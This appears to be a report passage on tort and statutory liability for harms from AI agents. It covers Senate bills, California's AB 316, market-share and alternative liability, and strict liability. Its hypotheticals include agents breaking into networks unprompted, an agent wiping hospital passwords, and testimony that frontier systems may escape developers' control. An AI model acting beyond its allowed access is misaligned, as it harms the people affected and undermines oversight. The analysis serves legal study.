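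Strict liability would be a large change. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Lior replies in the same article that proving negligence may be easier than it sounds, because a court can infer fault when an autonomous car runs a red light, without examining the software. That inference is weaker when an agent makes an unusual choice in the middle of a long task, where no rule as clear as a red light applies.

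### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying that agents are products and that a company that recklessly makes one should be responsible if the agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

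Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that the hacking law's intent requirement was written for human perpetrators. He was more optimistic about civil law, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Still, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended liability without fault for serious injuries and deaths. These proposals suggest that Ohm, like Weil, doubts that existing law will always allow someone to be held liable.

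The hearing may also matter as evidence. LaCasse reports that the witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems will advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. After such testimony, a developer will find it hard to argue that loss of control in general was unforeseeable, though it can still argue that the particular act was unforeseeable.

### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

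On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote that they planned to. It has not become law.

The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

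For developers, this replaces the question of intent with one close to negligence. Knowledge would usually be easy to prove, because frontier developers test their models' hacking skills and often publish the results. The parties would more likely dispute whether the precautions were reasonable, and presumably whether better ones would have stopped the attack. This standard is low for a crime, which usually requires more than carelessness. Before the hearing, Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design. Recklessness would be harder to prove but easier to defend as a basis for prison sentences.

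In the operator's clause, "recklessly" could describe the agent's conduct or the operator's. If it describes the agent's, a court would have to decide what recklessness means for something with no legal state of mind. If it describes the operator's, the clause would add less to existing law.

### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers more cases but only removes one defence. In any civil suit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, compares this defence to one Air Canada tried after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a Canadian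 tribunal rejected the argument. The committee conceded that nobody appeared to have used the defence in California and that it probably would not have succeeded.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability and so risk imposing strict liability. The committee answered that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. The legislature then made this clearer in the enacted text, which lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A claimant must therefore still prove every element of negligence, or a defect, and in a fraud case must prove intent.

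The table applies both measures to four cases.

| Case | AI Agent Accountability Act | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with permission to use hospital servers cancels passwords by mistake | Probably doesn't apply, because the agent had access and nobody meant to do damage | The developer and contractor can't blame the agent's autonomy; the families must still prove negligence or a defect, and causation |
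| A gang uses Alder's model to attack hospitals | Alder is liable if its precautions were unreasonable | Little effect, because Alder would blame the gang |
| A man releases a pathogen after a model's advice | Doesn't apply | Little effect, because Alder would blame the man |
| An agent breaks into another company's network unprompted | The developer is liable if its precautions were unreasonable; the operator only if it knew of the danger | Bars the autonomy defence; the victim must still prove the rest of its claim |

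Hawley's example of a crashed emergency room would therefore count only if an agent hacked it, not if the hospital's own agent broke it by accident.

AB 316 will be hardest to apply in the last case. A developer may not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments. If judges accept a detailed description of what had to be foreseen, developers can keep most of the forbidden defence by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability.

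## What do courts do when several defendants could have caused the harm?

Suppose the man who released the pathogen in the office building had first destroyed his laptop. He left a note saying that an unnamed AI model had corrected the one step he could not get right. Payment records show that he had accounts with Alder, Birch and a third developer, Cedar, and all three have deleted their logs from those months. If each model is equally likely to have supplied the correction, the probability that any one developer's model did so is 33%. The families would lose against all three developers, even though one of the three almost certainly helped the attack succeed.

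Courts have faced the same gap in proof in cases involving shotguns, a pregnancy drug and asbestos dust, and in each kind of case some courts relaxed the ordinary rule of causation so that victims could recover damages.

### Which model was it, or did several contribute?

Victims don't need a special rule if they can prove that several models contributed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), an asbestos case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Scott gave the example of two careless drivers who collide and injure a pedestrian. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole loss from either driver, and the driver who pays can then claim a contribution from the other.

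The same rule would apply if Birch's model wrote a faulty repair script and Alder's agent ran it on the hospitals' servers. If both developers were negligent and the outage would not have happened without both mistakes, the families could sue either developer for the full damages.

Joint and several liability normally covers only harm that a court can't divide. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court contrasted two asbestos diseases. Asbestosis gets worse with each exposure, so courts can make each employer pay for part of it. Mesothelioma is a cancer whose severity doesn't depend on the amount of dust, so courts can't divide the harm. The extortion gang's attacks on twelve hospitals are easy to divide, because the gang used Alder's model to attack eight of them and Birch's to attack four.

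The all-or-nothing standard of proof can also be unfair to defendants. Suppose investigators knew those totals but not which model had attacked which hospital. Each hospital could say there was a two-thirds chance that Alder's model had attacked it. If courts accepted that figure as proof, Alder would pay for all twelve hospitals, or $700 million, although its model did only $467 million of the damage, and Birch would pay nothing.

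### Two hunters and one pellet

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men, Tice and Simonson. Both fired at a bird that flew between them and Summers, who was 75 yards away and in plain view. A pellet hit him in the eye. They had used the same type of gun and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. Each man was equally likely to have fired it, so the probability for each was 50%, just short of the civil standard of "more likely than not".

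In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to two hunters who had both fired towards Summers. Each had to prove that he had not fired the pellet that injured Summers. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. The court reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers, and that if one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

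Every defendant must have acted wrongfully, and the victim must normally sue everyone who could have caused the harm. Courts disagree about whether the defendants must also know more than the victim about who caused it. New York's highest court says they generally must, because the rule is meant to make defendants reveal who was responsible. California's highest court says they don't have to, since the hunters probably knew no more than Summers did.

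The families could use this rule against Alder, Birch and Cedar if all three had carelessly left out a filter for weapons requests. The rule would fail if Cedar's filter was as good as anyone could reasonably expect, because Cedar would have done nothing wrong and its model might have been the one that helped the man. Alternative liability would work best in a closed setting, such as a hospital that had authorised only two agents and knew that one of them had wiped its records.

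### A drug with about 200 makers

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters ten or more years after birth. Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour removed and sued several manufacturers, but she couldn't show which of them had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had sold DES, all using the same formula, and pharmacists dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

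In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply alternative liability because only five companies were before it, and there was a real chance that none of them had made the pills. Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together by relying on each other's tests and copying each other's marketing. The court said this was common practice in industry and did not show a shared plan to sell an untested drug. AI developers could make the same argument about building on each other's published research.

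The court created a new rule, market-share liability. If Sindell sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each of them would have to prove that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Any company that could not prove this would pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

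Market-share liability is meant to be roughly accurate over many cases. Suppose 1,000 daughters each have a claim worth $1 million, and a company made 10% of the pills. If everyone knew which company made which pills, the company would pay about 100 daughters in full, or $100 million. Under market-share liability, it pays each of the 1,000 daughters $100,000, also $100 million in total.

Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company could have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the injury. He also thought that shifting the burden of proof guaranteed that the victims would win on causation, because neither side could prove whether a particular company had caused the injury.

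Later decisions narrowed the rule. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that one company's 10% of national sales was not a substantial share. In 1988 it decided that each company pays only its own share, so victims lose the shares of companies that are bankrupt or that they can't sue. It also ruled out market-share claims for fraud, because fraud depends on what each company knew. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa rejected claims from victims who could not identify the manufacturer.

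New York adopted a version of the rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), when nearly 500 DES cases were pending in its courts. California had spent years trying to work out market shares for smaller areas before settling on the national market, so the New York Court of Appeals used the national market from the start. Unlike California's courts, it refused to release a company that could prove it had not made a particular victim's pills. The court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, and thought a company would receive a windfall if it escaped liability because its pills had a recognizable shape. The court limited its rule to DES, which it called "a singular case".

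For AI, California's version seems clearly better. If Alder could prove from complete logs that the attacker never used its model, it would avoid liability under California's rule but would still be liable for its market share under New York's. New York's rule would therefore give developers less reason to keep records that could identify which model caused the harm.

### Asbestos in England

Arthur Fairchild inhaled asbestos in several jobs and died of mesothelioma in 1996. Scientists could not determine which job had exposed him to the fibres that caused the cancer, so the Court of Appeal rejected his widow's claim. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Under the Fairchild exception, a claimant can establish causation by proving that a defendant wrongfully and materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham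 pointed out that otherwise an employer could avoid liability by hiring only people whom other employers had already exposed.

His strict conditions were that at least two defendants must have broken a duty to protect the worker from asbestos, the worker must have the disease, asbestos at work must be the only plausible cause, and the limits of science must be what prevents proof. The Lords distinguished an earlier case, *Wilsher*, in which a premature baby lost his sight. A doctor had negligently let him have too much oxygen, but there were four other possible causes, which worked differently.

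*Barker* loosened one of these conditions and cut the damages. Mr Barker had inhaled asbestos while working for two negligent employers and again while working for himself. The Lords held that the exception still applied, even though his own carelessness was one source of the exposure. But because nobody had proved that either employer caused the disease, each should pay only for its share of the risk (proportionate liability). Lord Hoffmann compared this to a raffle, in which someone who buys more tickets has a larger chance of winning.

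This was hard on families when employers had gone out of business. In another case decided with *Barker*, two insolvent companies accounted for 83% of the time a Mr Patterson had spent working with asbestos, so his estate could expect only about 17% of its damages.

Parliament reversed that part of the decision within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for negligently exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos must pay for the whole loss, and can claim contributions from others responsible. In *Sienkiewicz*, the only defendant had added 18% to the asbestos exposure Enid Costello would have had from the general atmosphere. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, there was about a 15% chance that the extra dust caused her cancer, yet the company had to pay in full. Lord Phillips, quoted by Local Government Lawyer, described the consequences for such employers as "draconian"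 but said that Parliament had willed them.

The Act covers only mesothelioma. In a 2016 case about lung cancer, the Court of Appeal applied the Fairchild exception but made each employer pay only its share of the damages, according to the At Work Partnership's legal news service. The Mesothelioma Act 2014 set up a separate payment scheme for mesothelioma victims who can't sue any employer or insurer.

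It is unclear whether English courts would use the exception outside industrial disease. A comment from BIICL, a London legal research institute, noted that the Lords in *Barker* did not say whether the exception was confined to asbestos. The Lords did require the possible causes to work in the same way. Advice from Alder's model and advice from Birch's might meet that test, but a textbook, a friend and a model look more like the different causes in *Wilsher*. The developers would also argue that the families cannot prove causation because a log was deleted, not because of a limit of science.

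### Dividing a billion dollars

Suppose the families' losses come to $1 billion. Alder has 50% of the market, Birch 30% and Cedar 20%, and Birch is insolvent. To calculate proportionate liability, a court also needs to know how risky each model was. Assume Alder's and Birch's models were equally risky per unit of market share, but Cedar's weak safeguards made its model six times as likely to help an attacker. Multiplying each company's market share by its model's relative risk gives weights of 50, 30 and 120, so Alder's share of the risk is 25%, Birch's is 15% and Cedar's is 60%.

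| Rule | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays | Families receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, if Alder and Cedar then split the bill by market share | $714 million | $0 | $286 million | $1 billion |
| Market-share liability | $500 million | $0 | $200 million | $700 million |
| Proportionate liability | $250 million | $0 | $600 million | $850 million |

Under joint and several liability, the families could collect the whole $1 billion from Cedar, which would then have to seek Alder's share from Alder. If Cedar were insolvent instead of Birch, the families would still receive the full amount under this rule, compared with $800 million under market-share liability and only $400 million under proportionate liability. The difference matters because a small company with weak safeguards is probably the most likely of the three to go bankrupt after a catastrophe.

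Under Washington State's version of market-share liability, the developer with the worst records of its market share would pay much of the damages that would otherwise go unpaid. The rule presumes that all the defendants have equal shares. Each can prove that its own share is smaller, and the shares of those that can't are increased to make up the difference. If Cedar proved its 20% share and nobody could establish the other two, Alder would pay the remaining $800 million.

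### Are AI models interchangeable?

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that market-share liability suits AI well because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some of the harm may appear only years later. Lior also thinks the rule would encourage developers to track the products they release. The moral argument is that companies that learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

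The size of the industry does help Lior's argument. Before *Sindell*, a federal court in New York had allowed a claim by children injured by blasting caps of unknown make. The six manufacturers they sued made up almost the entire American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The court in *Sindell* refused to extend that reasoning to 200 drug companies, but there are far fewer frontier developers. In the blasting-cap case, however, the children still had to prove that one of the six had probably made the caps.

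Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use market-share liability outside DES cases, mainly because other products aren't interchangeable. AI models aren't interchangeable either. Every DES pill contained the same molecule, so every maker's pills were dangerous for the same reason. But one developer's model may refuse questions about a pathogen that another's answers in detail, and even two versions of the same model can differ this much. Models trained with similar methods aren't necessarily equally dangerous.

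Delay is also a weaker reason for the rule in most AI cases. DES victims lost their evidence because a generation had passed, whereas a hospital outage is obvious the same night. Lior's examples, including AI-assisted gene editing and some harms from facial recognition, fit the rule better.

The closest AI equivalent of DES may be a single open-weight model that many cloud companies offer. If thirty companies host copies of the model and nobody can tell which of them served the attacker, the product is the same apart from any changes the hosts have made. A court could sensibly divide liability among careless hosts in proportion to how much each had used the model. The victims wouldn't need market-share liability to sue the model's developer, because they would already know who developed it.

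### Does market share track risk?

Under market-share liability, Cedar would pay 20% of the loss in the billion-dollar example, although it creates 60% of the risk. Better safeguards would not reduce its bill unless they also drove away customers. Alder, whose technology is much safer, would pay more than twice as much as Cedar. Market-share liability worked tolerably for DES because a company's share of sales was a good estimate of its share of the harm.

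A court could define the market more narrowly, for example by counting only conversations about dangerous pathogens. That would track risk better, but the developers might be the only ones with the figures, and they would probably disagree about what to count. Even the broad market is hard to define, because one company could lead in revenue while another leads in users, and a free model has no sales.

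Catastrophes are also rare, so a developer's payments may never average out as they do across a thousand DES claims. If there is only one attack, Alder pays $500 million for harm that its model either did or didn't help to cause. This objection isn't decisive, because a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to consider the average cost of possible disasters, and having to pay 50% of the damages every time can affect that decision as much as a 50% chance of paying them all. This works only if the shares reflect the real probabilities, which is another reason to prefer shares based on risk.

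Wisconsin's rule for DES comes close to this, because it divides liability according to the risk each company created for the particular victim. New York rejected it as too slow for hundreds of cases with scores of defendants. A single catastrophe with three developers would be much easier to handle. The parties could test each model with the attacker's likely questions, although they would need the versions he could have used at the time.

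### Sources that nobody can bring to court

The families' case so far depends on the assumption that one of three developers' models helped the attacker. That assumption is probably the weakest part of their case, because he could also have downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home. That model's developer may be easy to name but based abroad, and a court can't order a company to pay if it has no jurisdiction over it. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley*, a student note on the DES cases, discusses this limit on market-share liability. If a stranger had removed the model's safeguards and shared the altered copy, the families might never learn who did it.

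Alternative liability would usually fail here, since the victims couldn't sue everyone who might be responsible. Market-share liability requires only that the defendants together hold a substantial share of the market, but nobody has a reliable count of how often people run downloaded models on their own computers. Sindell claimed that six or seven companies had made 90% of all the drug DES, but the victims' families could not easily make a similar claim about the sources available to a would-be murderer.

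Someone planning mass murder also has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and asks for a credit card, so the choice of model isn't random. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had kept their logs and a search found nothing, it would be more likely that the man used a model on his own computer. Market shares among commercial services may therefore be least informative in the cases where nobody can identify the model.

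Joint and several liability would solve the families' problem by making the developers they can find pay for those they can't. Lord Hoffmann warned about this result in *Barker*, citing American asbestos cases in which liability was moving towards companies that had played a very small part but could still pay. Parliament accepted the unfairness to help people dying of mesothelioma, but in those cases every defendant had wrongfully exposed the victim to asbestos. Making Alder pay a billion dollars would be harder to justify when the most likely source is a stranger's copy of someone else's model. Proportionate liability would avoid that, but the families would bear the stranger's share of the loss unless a public fund like the British mesothelioma scheme paid it.

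## Should liability depend on negligence, on a defect, or on neither?

Most of the special rules for cases with several defendants help victims only if each defendant did something wrong, as both hunters had in *Summers*. Scholars and legislators disagree about whether the victims of an AI disaster should have to prove wrongdoing at all. A negligence claim requires that the developer was careless, and a product liability claim requires that its model was defective. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity requires neither. The hospital families must prove causation whichever claim they choose.

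| What the families must prove | Negligence | Design defect | Strict liability under the ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the developer's conduct | Yes | No, though much of the evidence is the same | No |
| A flaw in the model | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for using the claim | The developer owed the patients a duty of care | The model is a product, and the developer sold or distributed it | The developer, the model and the harm meet the Act's definitions |
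| Cause in fact | The patients would have lived if the developer had taken care | The patients would have lived if the model had lacked the defect | The patients would have lived without the model |
| Proximate cause | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A case can depend on which comparison is used for cause in fact. In the earlier example, 71% of successful attackers needed the model, but only 12% needed the safeguard to be missing. The victims would usually fail under a defect test as well as in negligence, because the defect would be the same missing safeguard.

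### Benefits that developers don't collect

Negligence is the only one of the three standards that clearly applies to AI developers today. Most scholars of AI liability want to replace it or add to it. Ramakrishnan defends it, mainly because models bring large benefits to people who don't pay the developer for them.

Suppose a developer offers a free medical chatbot that earns it $60 million a year. Users gain $1 billion from earlier diagnoses, and wrong answers cause $100 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under a negligence rule, the developer keeps the chatbot running and the injured users receive nothing. Under strict liability, the developer owes more than it earns, so it shuts the chatbot down even though the benefit to users is ten times the harm.

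An English judge took the opposite view in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about damage from a dangerous machine. The judge reasoned that if the owner's profits won't cover the damage, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This view is fairer to the people the machine injures. But the chatbot's profits are a poor measure of its value, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market.

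Supporters of strict liability, including Gabriel Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, answer that the government should subsidise the benefits and make developers pay for all the harm. A general subsidy would keep the chatbot available, but Ramakrishnan replies that it would not change how the chatbot answers a particular question. If someone asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, the developer gains almost nothing from a useful answer and pays if the person takes an overdose, so it has reason to make the model refuse. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would change the developer's decision, and no legislature could set a subsidy for every kind of answer.

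This argument is weaker against a law limited to catastrophes, because a single overdose would not trigger it. But the ARCH Act totals harm over twelve months, so a popular medical chatbot's ordinary errors could together trigger it.

### Fraud without physical injury

Negligence also leaves some victims without a claim, because developers generally have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer failed to test it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender that had relied on a careless audit recover its losses from the accountants. The developer is in the same legal position as the accountants, although most people would think the two cases are very different.

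Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. The most persuasive reason for this duty is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to deceive. A fairly close precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of an employee's fraud sue the bank that employed him, because it knew or should have known that he might commit fraud.

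A broader duty would make too many people liable. If everyone had to take care not to cause emotional distress, a developer might be liable for retiring a chatbot that its users loved. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud might make a programming teacher liable for a student's scam.

The narrower duty could help a company in Hugging Face's position. An agent that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it may force the owner to spend heavily on an investigation, and Ramakrishnan notes that tort law currently offers no compensation for that. A court could borrow the standard from the federal hacking statute, but would then have to decide what counts as intent in a model, which SB 1047's crime test left open.

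### What makes a model defective?

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The hospital families might succeed under this test, since nobody expects a tool that repairs software updates to cut off the alarms from the wards. The families of those killed with a pathogen would have more trouble, because the model did what the attacker hoped and ordinary consumers probably have no settled expectations about how well a weapons filter should work.

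The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Many states require the claimant to describe a safer alternative. But in California, according to the standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant has to prove only that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks.

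In the earlier negligence example, the families had to show that the missing approval check was worth its cost. Under California's instruction, the developer would have to show that the model's benefits outweighed its risks even without the check. If nobody could produce reliable figures, the developer would lose. Even so, Ramakrishnan calls the consumer-expectations test arguably the only truly strict test for design defects.

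Both tests apply only to products. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observed that courts had seldom ruled on whether software was a product, and that the most common answer seemed to be no unless it was part of a physical object. That may be changing. Like the Florida judge in *Garcia*, a Missouri appeals court treated an app as a product in 2025, in a case about Lyft's ride-hailing service. But two courts in California disagreed with each other about social media in 2023. A federal judge accepted that some features of the platforms could be products, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

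Even after a favourable ruling, product liability would cover only products that someone has sold or distributed. If an insider steals a model's weights and uses them to kill people, the developer hasn't sold or distributed anything. The victims could still claim that the developer was negligent in guarding the weights. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to protect anthrax from theft and criminal misuse.

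A jury that has to judge a design may also overlook the real mistake. Suppose an automated filter flagged the attacker's conversations with Alder's model and Alder's staff ignored the warnings. The model worked as designed, so questions about a better design would only distract the jury from what the staff did.

### Two product liability bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the model bill that would treat frontier models as products even when developers sell them as a service, would partly answer this objection. It directs courts to consider the developer's testing, monitoring and response to incidents when deciding whether a model is defective, so they would take the ignored warnings into account.

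The bill's provision on human control would help the hospital families most. A court would ask whether, under realistic conditions, a person could have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time. An emergency stop button would not be enough if the agent could cancel every password before anyone pressed the button. A developer could lose even if it had followed the industry's best practice.

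Unlike the ARCH Act, this bill can make deployers and distributors jointly liable with the developer. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense fails if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. The defense probably doesn't cover the removal of safeguards from an open-weight model, since users have done this many times.

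The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists the claim's grounds as defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when deployed. A design claim would normally require a reasonable alternative design. The text on congress.wiki makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, which might apply if a developer sold a model that could give expert help with weapons and had no filter.

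According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm had already happened. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers before making a system available in the United States. This would help victims of a foreign open-weight model start a suit, but the developer might have no American assets to pay them. The requirement would also be hard to enforce against a developer that only posted its weights online.

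### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts sets two conditions for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The older Restatement (Second) lists six factors, including the activity's value to the community.

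Developing frontier AI might qualify for strict liability as an abnormally dangerous activity. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few companies develop such models and that the risks could be unusually large, but warn that courts seldom extend the doctrine to new activities. Courts have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous products, such as gun manufacturers, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. This defence is weaker for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it keeps control of the model.

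Ramakrishnan thinks the doctrine will fit less well as building dangerous models becomes more common among companies. It would also be hard to limit the rule to dangerous abilities. Finding weaknesses in computer code helps both defenders and attackers, so a court would have to weigh benefits against risks to decide whether the ability was abnormally dangerous, much as it would in a negligence case.

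One of Weil's two main arguments for strict liability is that negligence depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions, but some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. Victims can't show that a developer missed a reasonable precaution if none existed.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

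This answers Weil only where the release was unreasonable. Suppose a model brings society $50 billion of benefits a year and, even with every sensible precaution, causes an average of $100 million of harm. No jury should call its release negligent, so under a negligence rule the victims would bear the $100 million. If the developer earned $5 billion from the model, it could easily pay them and would still release it, unlike the medical chatbot's developer, which earned too little to pay. Strict liability seems better here because the victims are compensated and society keeps the model.

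Weil also argues that strict liability would make causation easier to prove. Suppose the developer should have tested its agent for another month. In a negligence claim, the hospital families would have to prove that the extra tests would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. Strict liability would require them to prove only that the agent caused the deaths.

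Courts have often made causation easier to prove when the carelessness was clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors prescribed an excessive dose of a drug to a woman who then developed a fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him, and the captain made no attempt to rescue him. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody knew whether a search would have saved the sailor.

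Ramakrishnan suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that removing the need to prove fault could make causation harder to prove, because judges might examine it more strictly if they no longer heard evidence of the developer's carelessness. A family with strong evidence of fault but weak evidence of causation might therefore prefer to sue in negligence, even where a strict liability statute was available.

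### Sections 5 and 6 of the ARCH Act

Section 5 of the Future of Life Institute's bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so families would not have to argue over whether strict liability applies to it. The institute's one-page summary adds that victims would not have to prove a defect, which it calls a significant hurdle in product liability.

But the Act contains no presumption of causation, so the hospital families would still have to answer the argument that the failed update had already corrupted the servers. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had all deleted their logs, the families of the people killed with a pathogen would still lose against all three, because the Act's joint liability covers only successive developers of one model.

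Foreseeability also affects liability in some cases, even though the Act bars the defence that a model acted unexpectedly. Earlier developers are not liable if their contributions were too remote to be a proximate cause, and developers share the cost partly according to how directly each one's work led to the harm.

Section 6 exempts everyone except frontier developers and companies under common control with them, so victims can easily decide whom to sue. But it may also make the developer pay for someone else's mistake. If the contractor had ignored the developer's instructions and given the agent unlimited access to the hospital servers, the developer would still owe the families the whole loss. The Act lets the developer seek contribution from other developers but has no such provision for contractors. The developer might recover part of the money from the contractor under general state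 law, which the Act leaves in place.

### Liability for what agents do to strangers

Two proposals in Congress focus on third parties, people who have no agreement with the developer. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan was releasing a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

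Clearer rules on who is liable would help most when an agent acts unprompted, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but much less when nobody can tell whose agent it was.

The SAFE AI Act began mainly as a regulatory proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but not compensation for victims. The discussion draft that Transformer described in December would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

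That phrase would divide the cases in this report sensibly. The hospital outage should qualify, because nobody intended the agent to cancel the passwords and the patients were strangers to the developer. The extortion gang's attacks probably would not, since the gang wanted its agents to break in. The pathogen attack would be even harder to include, because the attacker carried it out and the model only advised him.

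If the draft requires no proof of fault, it would impose strict liability for malfunctions but leave misuse to negligence. This would avoid Ramakrishnan's strongest examples against strict liability, in which a useful model helps someone who turns out to be a criminal. It would not avoid all of them, because a medical chatbot's mistake is also unintended. Liability for such a mistake would depend heavily on whether a wrong answer counts as an "action" and whether a patient who uses the chatbot counts as a third party.

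### When the damage exceeds the company

No liability standard can make a company pay more than it has. A developer worth $5 billion loses $5 billion whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so once damage exceeds $5 billion, it has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. Nuclear law deals with this partly by making every reactor operator contribute to the cost of an accident. AI developers have no similar arrangement.

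Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer, which is worth $5 billion, can choose among three safety programmes. The averages below follow from those figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average total cost to society | Average total cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
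| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability altogether. The company's lawyers can then tell its managers that good safety practices might save the firm, which they can't do under strict liability.

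In this example, negligence works better than strict liability only if the court requires less safety than it should. If the court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer could pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme. But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive programme, because an extra $150 million would prevent an average of $800 million in damage. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

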